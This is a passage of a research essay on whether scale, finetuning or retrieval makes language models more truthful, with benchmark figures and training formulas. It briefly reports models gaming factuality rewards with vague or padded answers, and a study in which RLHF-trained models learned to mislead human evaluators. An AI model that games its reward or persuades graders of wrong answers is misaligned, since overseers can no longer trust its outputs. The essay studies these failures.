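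However, this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds one such list for every person or place. The table grew with the number of facts and made up 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment. When the table is included, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about models millions of times larger, because the largest set had only 49,920 facts.

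### The price of a rare fact

The best-known argument against relying on scale comes from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They studied how often a fact has to appear in a model's training data before the model can answer a question about it. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, their software counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. It did this for thousands of trivia and search questions across 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is crude, since only a third of the 300 matching documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

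Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions that had around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, so those questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the relationship is probably causal.

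They then took search questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted accuracy against the logarithm of model size. The BLOOM models, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, fell almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

This figure is now mainly of historical interest. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kandpal and colleagues give 10^15 parameters, a thousand times fewer, and note that the answer varies considerably with the test and the model family. The line also covers less than three orders of magnitude and has to be extended by nearly seven. The 2022 projection of TruthfulQA scores to 10^20 parameters has the same weakness.

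Another problem is that all the BLOOM models were trained on the same text, so the line shows the effect of adding parameters without adding text. Developers have since added a great deal of text. The largest models of 2022 were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the small model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that more text would help much, because large collections tend to cover the same facts. The number of relevant documents per question was very similar across the collections they compared. But text probably matters more for rare facts than they thought. The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for arbitrary facts depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the training text, and has no term for the number of parameters. If that bound limits a model, its developer needs either text that repeats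 the fact or a model that abstains.

### Newer models of the same size know no more

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for larger models. Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't derive, such as the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of obscure computer scientists. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the rest. The models had between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.

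Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of factual accuracy, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation between models. At that rate, gaining ten more points requires a model about four times as large. The gain depended heavily on how obscure the questions were. A tenfold increase added about 30 points on moderately obscure questions, 7 on the easiest, which nearly every model could answer, and 2 on the hardest. Larger models seem to know more obscure facts, but even the largest lack many of the most obscure ones.

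The more striking result concerns time. On tests of general ability such as reasoning, small models have improved so quickly that, by one well-known estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves every three and a half months. If knowledge of facts had improved as quickly, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The data are compatible with anything up to about 4.)

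Li's explanation is that skills can be compressed but arbitrary facts can't. A better method may teach a small model to reason as well as a large one used to, but it won't reduce the number of bits needed to store a museum's founding year. If this is right, developers can't use better training in place of parameters to store facts, or at least they haven't so far.

The way Li selected the questions probably exaggerates the effect of size. Li used six reference models, ordered from small to large, to measure each question's difficulty. If a smaller model got a question right and a larger one got it wrong, Li usually treated the question as ambiguous and dropped it. This removed about 15% of the questions and tilted the test towards those on which size helps. I would still expect a clear relationship with size without this filter, since Kandpal and colleagues didn't use one and found such a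 relationship among the BLOOM models.

Developers can also now add room for facts without a matching increase in the computation needed for each answer. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted these models' knowledge better than the number in use at any moment. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that a model using under 9% of its parameters at a time lost only about a quarter of its capacity.

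### Knowledge and guessing on AA-Omniscience

The questions in AA-Omniscience are closer to what people might ask at work. Jackson and colleagues used software to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of a ton of coal coke. The models have no search or other tools, and they are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

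In November 2025, accuracy among open-weight models generally rose with the number of parameters, but reliability did not. Jackson and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, which had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese open-weight model, because it guessed less often on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

Different models also led on different measures in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, the one-billion-parameter MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, and Jackson and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on net score, with 44.

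In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its test to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 reached an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the highest on both. This time a large company's flagship model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, though a model with 1.7 billion parameters was third with 8%.

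Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers, which is about 79 − 67 = 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. For the older models in the table, this share is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
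| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, which is a higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier. But it made far fewer false statements overall, because there were far fewer questions it couldn't answer. Even if it had guessed as freely as GPT-5, it would have been wrong on only 17% of the questions, compared with GPT-5's 49%. Most of Claude Fable 5.2's improvement over GPT-5 therefore came from knowing more answers rather than from guessing less.

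This is the best argument that more knowledge makes models more truthful, and it holds for Lin and colleagues' strict definition of truthfulness as well as for accuracy. A model can also make fewer false statements without having more knowledge. Claude 4.5 Haiku made fewer than any other 2025 model in the table, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

### Is it really size?

We can't tell from the table how much of the new knowledge came from additional parameters, because the leading companies rarely publish parameter counts. One exception is Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that its size may explain why it led on accuracy at the launch.

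Li estimates the sizes of other models from their factual accuracy. The estimate for GPT-5.5, for example, is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Using these estimates as evidence that factual accuracy increases with size would be circular, because Li assumes this to calculate them. The estimates are also inaccurate for models that often abstain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of that for Claude Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to the newer model abstaining more often, not to a smaller network.

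Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering can also raise factual accuracy. In Li's test, it added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and it lowered the score in some pairs, often because the model became more cautious. But it added 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, slightly more than the usual gain from a tenfold increase in size. The average benefit was greatest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the hardest, as we would expect if reasoning helps a model recall stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

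Improvements other than better pretraining clearly matter a great deal for general ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well. The reasoning models' scores on an index of many capability tests still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. This doesn't contradict Li, because the index covers far more than factual knowledge, and a model can become much better at maths and programming without knowing more facts.

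### The recent fall in pretraining loss

If models gain knowledge mainly through scale and better pretraining, then recent progress in pretraining should improve their factual accuracy. Researchers usually measure that progress by loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text it hasn't seen. Better predictions mean a lower loss.

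Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that tracking them is key to understanding progress in AI. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

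These figures are only indirect evidence about how well models learn facts. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model can get better at predicting code without learning anything about history or medicine. Even in ordinary text, most tokens have little to do with facts, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li, as well as Lu and colleagues, did not use average loss to measure knowledge. Cotra and Denain's lines also follow release dates rather than model sizes, so better training methods, as well as larger models, could have caused the faster fall.

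If loss falls just as quickly on text about the world, however, larger models should make fewer errors of ignorance. A model that has not learned somebody's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year has a loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9 on the date. If the text always gives the same, correct date, a model that assigns this date a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 and is also more truthful.

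With a popular myth, the two can come apart. Suppose that 70% of the pages that raise a certain question go on to give the myth and 30% give the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer 99% of the time, and the myth otherwise, has an average loss of

−0.7 × ln 0.01 − 0.3 × ln 0.99 ≈ 3.23.

If 70% of the training text on a question repeats a myth, a model reaches the lowest possible loss, 0.61, by repeating the myth 70% of the time. Pretraining therefore pushes a truthful model towards the myth, and more parameters only help it match the 70% more exactly.

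A better predictor may still learn to recognize contexts where a myth is unlikely to appear, which could partly explain why inverse scaling on TruthfulQA did not last. But a user who types a bare question gives the model little context, so the best prediction is whatever usually follows such a question on the web. To get a more truthful answer, the developer has to supply a better context or train the model on an objective other than prediction.

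## The case for finetuning

A pretrained model can have learned the right answer and still give a wrong one. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always replied "idk, probably Paris?" would be right, but its loss would be extremely high because the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and cities, including wrong ones, has a much lower loss, but an answer sampled from it will occasionally name the wrong city.

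Such a model needs only an adjustment that makes its best answer more likely than the others, which may take far less training than learning the facts did. This works only if the model has stored the truth, the people or systems grading its answers can recognize the truth, and the tendency to state it carries over to topics that the training left out.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

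Comparing different ways of asking for the same fact provides the best evidence that models encode facts they don't state. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures were concentrated on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. But it could directly recall only 63% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

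Most models also did worse on questions that reversed the order of the source text, such as one asking for the band when the text had named the band before the club. But on multiple-choice questions, they did no worse on reversed questions than on the others. By reasoning before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

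*Inside-Out* (2025) defines a model as having hidden knowledge when some function of its internal state ranks answers more accurately than anything based on its outputs. Across three models, the internal scores revealed more knowledge than the outputs did, with an average relative gap of 40%. That gap is large, but even if researchers can read a signal from inside a network, training can't necessarily bring it into the network's answers.

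Small models are the main difficulty for this argument, because finetuning can't bring out facts that a model didn't encode during pretraining. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter model had not encoded 85% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and the 27-billion-parameter model had not encoded 23%.

### How examples and rewards change the answers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave the first large demonstration of finetuning when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

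1. About 40 contractors wrote about 13,000 demonstrations of good responses, and OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.
3. The finetuned model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, which nobody had labelled. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

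For each pair in which a contractor preferred response *a* to response *b*, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where *r* is its score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A lead of two points for *a* corresponds to an 88% probability that a person prefers it. Training lowers the loss by widening the lead of preferred responses.

In the third step, the algorithm maximizes the average of

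r(y) − β log [p(y) / p₀(y)],

where p(y) is the probability that the model now gives to response *y*, and p₀(y) is the probability before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without it, the model could find strange responses that happen to score well.

The best possible solution to this problem gives each response a probability proportional to p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β), so the knowledge already stored in the model matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives a myth 70% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the myth. With β = 0.2, the correct answer rises to about 98%. If the model had initially given the correct answer only once in 10,000 attempts, the same reward would raise it to only about 1.5%. Reinforcement learning of this kind amplifies answers that the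 model already gives fairly often, but is a poor way to teach it answers it rarely gives.

### What InstructGPT achieved

Contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. Finetuning the largest version took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for the demonstrations and 60 for the reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on finetuning was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

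Most of those tasks were not factual questions. Nearly half the prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only about 12% asked an open question, so people could prefer InstructGPT even if it was no more truthful. Two other results measure truthfulness more directly. On tasks such as summarizing, where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, the finetuned models invented content in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The second result is from TruthfulQA, and the table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative.

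| Model | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
| After demonstrations | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT (also mixes in pretraining text) | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

Demonstrations improved the largest model only slightly on this measure. They raised its share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but nearly all the added true answers were uninformative. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. It helped the largest model most, as Lin, Hilton and Evans had expected in 2021.

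OpenAI mixed pretraining text back into finetuning to stop the model getting worse at other tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation. This lowered the TruthfulQA score at every model size. In the smallest model it removed most of the gain, and the share of true answers ended slightly below GPT-3's. This is possibly because further training on web text makes a model more likely to repeat the falsehoods in it, though Ouyang and colleagues did not test this.

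The finetuned models' scores are probably too high, because they come from GPT-judge, and Evans and colleagues got lower figures when people graded a sample of InstructGPT's answers. The result is still striking, because the reward did not put truthfulness first. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told its contractors to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion. It ranked truthfulness above helpfulness only in the final evaluations.

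### Rewarding facts directly

Tian and colleagues replaced the human judgement of quality with an automatic estimate of truth. Checking facts by hand is slow, and they cite a figure of about nine minutes for a professional to check one short biography. Their method for biographies needed no human labels at all:

1. Have the model write ten biographies of the same person.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
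3. Use a small finetuned model to check each claim against Wikipedia, and score the biography by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.
4. For every two biographies of the same person, label the one with the higher score as preferred.
5. Finetune the model on these pairs.

Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so 296 people yield up to 13,320. For a separate medical task, Tian and colleagues asked six questions about each of 150 conditions.

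For the last step they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The formula for the best possible model links each response's reward to the change in its probability, so that change can stand in for the reward. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives

−log σ( β log [p(a)/p₀(a)] − β log [p(b)/p₀(b)] ),

where *a* is now the more factual biography and *b* the less factual one. Training makes *a* more likely and *b* less likely, relative to the starting model, and the push weakens as the gap between them grows.

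In biographies of 59 people who were not in the training set, finetuning reduced the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's errors from 5.2 to 2.0 per biography and raised its correct facts from 12.2 to 17.1. On medical conditions that were not in the training set, its errors fell from 6.8 to 3.5 per answer, and its correct facts rose slightly. Its share of wrong claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had finetuned on human preferences.

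The additional correct facts are good evidence that the model already stored this knowledge, because it could not have learned them from the training pairs, which were about other people. A second version of the method, in which Tian and colleagues consulted no reference text, gives even more direct evidence. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and scored the claim by the share of answers that matched the most common one. With this reward, errors in Llama 2's biographies fell to 2.1, almost as low as with Wikipedia, though the number of correct facts also fell slightly. On medical questions, the same reward raised errors in the older Llama 1 model from 6.3 to 6.9.

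A model's consistency is therefore some evidence that its answers are true, but it can't be used to identify popular myths, because a model that gives the same myth 20 times out of 20 gets the highest score from this grader.

### Why ordinary finetuning can add errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) started from the observation that finetuning a model to be a helpful assistant often makes it less factual. They first tried a seemingly obvious way to make a model's biographies more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got more claims right when it could retrieve documents (55%, against 39% without), so they finetuned the same model on the biographies it had written with retrieval and then had it write without retrieval.

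The model got worse after learning from the better biographies, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% after learning from biographies it had written unaided. Preference training made the difference much larger. When the preferred biography in each pair was written with retrieval and the rejected one without, only 23.5% of claims were correct, and errors per biography rose from 22 to 35. When the model wrote both without retrieval and the preferred one was the more accurate, 41.6% of claims were correct.

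Lin, Gao and colleagues suggest that the retrieved material contained facts the model did not know, so that it learned to write confidently about unfamiliar things. Human demonstrations can have the same effect, since the people who write them may know things that the model does not. The usual rewards add to the problem by favoring long, detailed answers. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model show both effects:

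| Version of Llama 2 (70 billion) | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Finetuned on human demonstrations | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Then trained to follow instructions better | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| *FLAME* | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Meta's own chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

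To fix this, they have the model sort prompts by whether the response needs to be factual. The model learns from human demonstrations for prompts that don't need a factual response, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon, and from answers it wrote before any finetuning for those that do, such as a history of coffee. In the preference stage, they add pairs in which the preferred answer has the larger share of correct claims. The resulting model followed instructions as well as the ordinary one, but made 19% fewer errors in biographies and stated slightly more correct facts.

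This recovers only about half of the accuracy lost in ordinary finetuning. The result also complicates the good results of chat models on TruthfulQA. Ordinary finetuning can steer a model away from a well-known myth and also make it more likely to write at length about people it has little information about. On biographies, the second effect was stronger.

### Reinforcement learning for long answers

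Models that reason at length before they answer have made the problem more pressing. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of false claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for comparable models without this kind of reasoning. Developers had trained both models mainly with rewards for maths and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, unlike the claims in an essay on immigration law.

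Chen and colleagues built a substitute from VeriScore, a tool that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares them with Google results. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the search results support, their reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's, otherwise 0].

The first term of the reward is for accuracy, the second for detail, and the third for relevance and general quality. The researchers finetuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,000 prompts written by another model. They used 3,000 for demonstrations and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. Checking claims took about as much hardware as the training itself. The table gives averages over six tests, each with its own set of prompts.

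| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The judge rated the answers from the model with the best factual scores lowest. That model had learned to fill its answers with true but less relevant statements. In one early run, when asked who Leon Wildes is, the model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues chose the version in the bottom row, which made half as many unsupported claims as the starting model and about a quarter more supported ones.

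*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* takes a harsher approach. A checking model compares the whole answer with web pages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds even one. This gives the model being trained a reason to say less, and its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims that disappeared were wrong. Averaged over two tests of long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 66.2% to 37.7% for the 4-billion version.

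When the drift penalty was weaker, the model exploited the reward by writing brief, uninformative answers. In the same experiments, a reward based on the share of supported claims made answers vaguer, and the model's score on a general helpfulness test fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score fell only to 53.9.

Rewarding truth usually makes answers vague unless the developer adds something to prevent it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also checks claims against search results, reports that the model tended to shorten its long answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that VeriScore-type rewards include detail and relevance to avoid overly short responses.

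### Graders who reward convincing errors

All these methods are limited by the quality of their graders' judgments. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor. A contractor who doesn't know the answer can only reward the response that sounds right.

OpenAI also asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Evans and colleagues point out that a hedge such as "It is difficult to say definitively" is false if the question is easy to settle. Raters may still mistake such an answer for a careful one.

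*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a more serious failure, in which models trained on human approval became better at persuading evaluators, even of wrong answers. For comparison, the researchers trained models on correctness, using known answers for questions and automatic tests for programs. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers also grew much less than it had when approval was the reward. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators marked themselves as unsure.

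Replacing people with a general-purpose AI judge does not solve this. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used such a judge's overall rating as the reward, the share of false claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by 0.1 on a ten-point scale. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) keeps the preference pairs but also labels whether each answer is factual, to correct cases where preference and truth conflict.

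Checking separate claims against documents works better, and some human evidence supports this. When Tian and colleagues had people check the Llama 1 biographies against Wikipedia, the share of correct facts had risen from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as in the automatic score. Chen and colleagues did no human check because they estimated it would cost about $4 per response. They used different models to check claims during training and in the final test, but both relied on web searches, so an error that is common on the web could pass both.

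These graders also depend on retrieval. The finetuned model can answer without searching only because the developer searched during training. Answering therefore takes less compute, but the method is limited to subjects with good reference texts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does all its searching before reinforcement learning starts. It prepares a checklist of verified facts that the base model had already stated, then rewards the model being trained for covering them.

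### From the training topics to others

A few thousand prompts cover very little of what people ask, so finetuning is efficient only if it also improves answers to other questions. Tian and colleagues tested their models on new people and new medical conditions, but used separate training data for biographies and medical questions. Their results show that finetuning on some people's biographies can make a model more truthful about other people, but not whether it would improve medical answers.

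Later experiments give better evidence. Lin, Gao and colleagues trained on general instructions and improved accuracy by six or seven points on two broader sets of questions, as well as on biographies. Chen and colleagues modelled some of their training prompts on only one of their six tests, but accuracy rose by 19 to 33 points on all six. The all-or-nothing reward changed both short and long answers, and did not damage performance in maths or programming. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French, although more than 96% of its finetuning data was in English.

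Reasoning models are the clearest evidence that training a model to be correct in one domain does not easily make it more factual in others. Their training on maths and programming rewards only correct results, yet they were less factual than comparable models on Chen and colleagues' tests. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) responds by adding factuality to the reward. It keeps the reward for a correct final answer, but also has another model check whether the evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning.

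Myths may be another separate problem. Lin, Gao and colleagues report better scores on TruthfulQA than after ordinary finetuning, but the scores measure word overlap with reference answers, which is a crude test of truth. The experiments on long answers mainly measure errors of ignorance about people, places and events, not imitative falsehoods. Fan and colleagues' experiment is still the best evidence that rewarding true answers also reduces myths.

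## The case for retrieval

Finetuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts, and pretraining needs many parameters and repetitions to store them. A datastore needs only one passage for each fact. The case for retrieval is that a model should use its parameters for language and reasoning, which every question requires, and look up particulars such as the year a bridge opened.

People can also read, correct or delete a passage, which is much harder to do with a fact stored in parameters.

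### How the search works

A good example is CompactDS, a datastore of 380 billion words that Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built for research. The first three steps happen once, and the rest happen for every question:

1. Software splits each document into passages of 256 words. The 639 million documents in CompactDS make 1.9 billion passages.
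2. An encoder, which is a neural network for comparing texts, turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts about similar things get similar vectors.
3. The system builds an index of the vectors. At full precision they would fill more than five terabytes of memory, so the index groups them into clusters and replaces each vector with a short approximate code. This takes 456 gigabytes, which fits on one large server.
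4. The encoder turns the question into a vector too. The system looks for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with it, meaning the sum q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … over all 768 positions, and fetches up to 1,000 candidates.
5. A second, larger encoder compares the question with these candidates more exactly, using full-precision vectors stored on disk, and the system keeps the best three or ten. As an optional extra, a language model can read the question together with each passage and score how helpful the passage is.
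6. The system puts the chosen passages in front of the question, with the best one last so that it stands next to the question. The reader then writes its answer.

Suppose somebody asks when the fictional Aldmoor Bridge opened, and the datastore has three passages. The vectors are also invented, and they have three numbers instead of 768. The question's vector is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1).

| Passage | Vector | Inner product | Helpfulness (0–10) |
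|---|---|---|---|
| A. Aldmoor Bridge closed for repairs in 1974. | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.96 | 2 |
| B. The mayor opened the new crossing at Aldmoor in 1931. | (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.94 | 9 |
| C. Most stone bridges in the county have three arches. | (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.55 | 0 |

For passage B, the inner product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.94. If the system keeps two passages, it drops C. Passage A ranks first because it names the bridge and gives a year, but a language model that reranks the passages by reading each alongside the question should score B higher, because only B answers it. The reader then receives A, B and the question, in that order, and can answer "1931". If the system had skipped the reranking and kept only one passage, the reader would have received only A's date and might well have answered "1974".

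### Building retrieval into training

Any language model can use this method, because the passages are just more text in its input. Some earlier systems changed the network itself. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which searches the datastore after every 64 tokens it writes. It fetches similar stretches of text, along with the words that followed them in the original documents. A small extra network encodes this material, and additional layers in the main network use it to predict the next 64 tokens. If RETRO has just written a few lines about a battle, it can draw on how other documents about that battle continued.

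RETRO had 7.5 billion parameters and a datastore of 1.75 trillion tokens. On most parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text, it predicted the next words better than Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Gopher (280 billion). It did no better than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and technical support chats, for which the datastore probably had little useful text.

A model can predict text well without answering questions truthfully, and one with a huge datastore can sometimes predict a test document by copying from a near-duplicate. Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO exploited such overlaps more than ordinary models did. Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, is a better test of truthfulness. After finetuning, RETRO answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval.

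In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) trained the search and the reader together. Training an encoder for search normally requires people to label which passages answer which questions, but Atlas uses the reader's predictions instead, so it needs only questions and answers. For each fetched passage, it measures how probable the correct answer becomes when the reader is given that passage, then trains the encoder to score passages in proportion to those probabilities. If the reader gave the correct answer, "1931", a probability of 0.6 with passage B and 0.1 with either A or C, the training targets would be 75% for B and 12.5% each for A and C.

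Atlas, with 11 billion parameters and 64 training examples, answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 39.6% for PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. The two tests were not exactly equivalent, because Izacard and colleagues finetuned Atlas on its examples, while PaLM was only given examples in its prompt. The 64 examples also don't include Atlas's pretraining, which trained it to fill in missing words with access to retrieved passages.

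Practice with retrieved passages during pretraining mattered more than the search itself. In tests of a 3-billion-parameter version, the score on Natural Questions was 6.5% without retrieval and 9.0% when retrieval began at finetuning. The score rose to 39.9% when the reader had also practised with retrieved passages during pretraining while the search encoder stayed fixed, and to 45.0% when the encoder was trained as well.

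Atlas did less well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. With five examples per subject, it scored 47.9%, slightly above GPT-3's 43.9% but far below Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval, which scored 67.5%. In 2022, retrieval could make up for having far fewer parameters on trivia questions, but not in subjects that also required reasoning.

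Newer language models can use passages in their prompts without this special training, and adding text to the prompt has become the usual method.

### Rare facts

If the argument for retrieval is right, retrieval should help most with facts that models have seldom seen. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built the PopQA test to check this in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They used templates to turn 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, into 14,000 questions. They rated the popularity of each question's subject by how many people visited its Wikipedia page in a month.

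Larger models did better overall, but almost all of the improvement was on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those correct answers were probably guesses, since a model can often infer a person's country from their name.

This result probably understates the benefit of scale. Li's more recent test, which included models with over a trillion parameters, found large gains from size on moderately obscure facts and hardly any on the most obscure. The models of 2022 may have been too small to show these gains. Even so, when Mallen and colleagues added a single Wikipedia paragraph to each question, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval, both overall and on the 4,000 rarest questions.

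GPT-3 also improved with retrieval, by 7 percentage points overall, but this average hides losses as well as gains:

| GPT-3 on PopQA | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without retrieval | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

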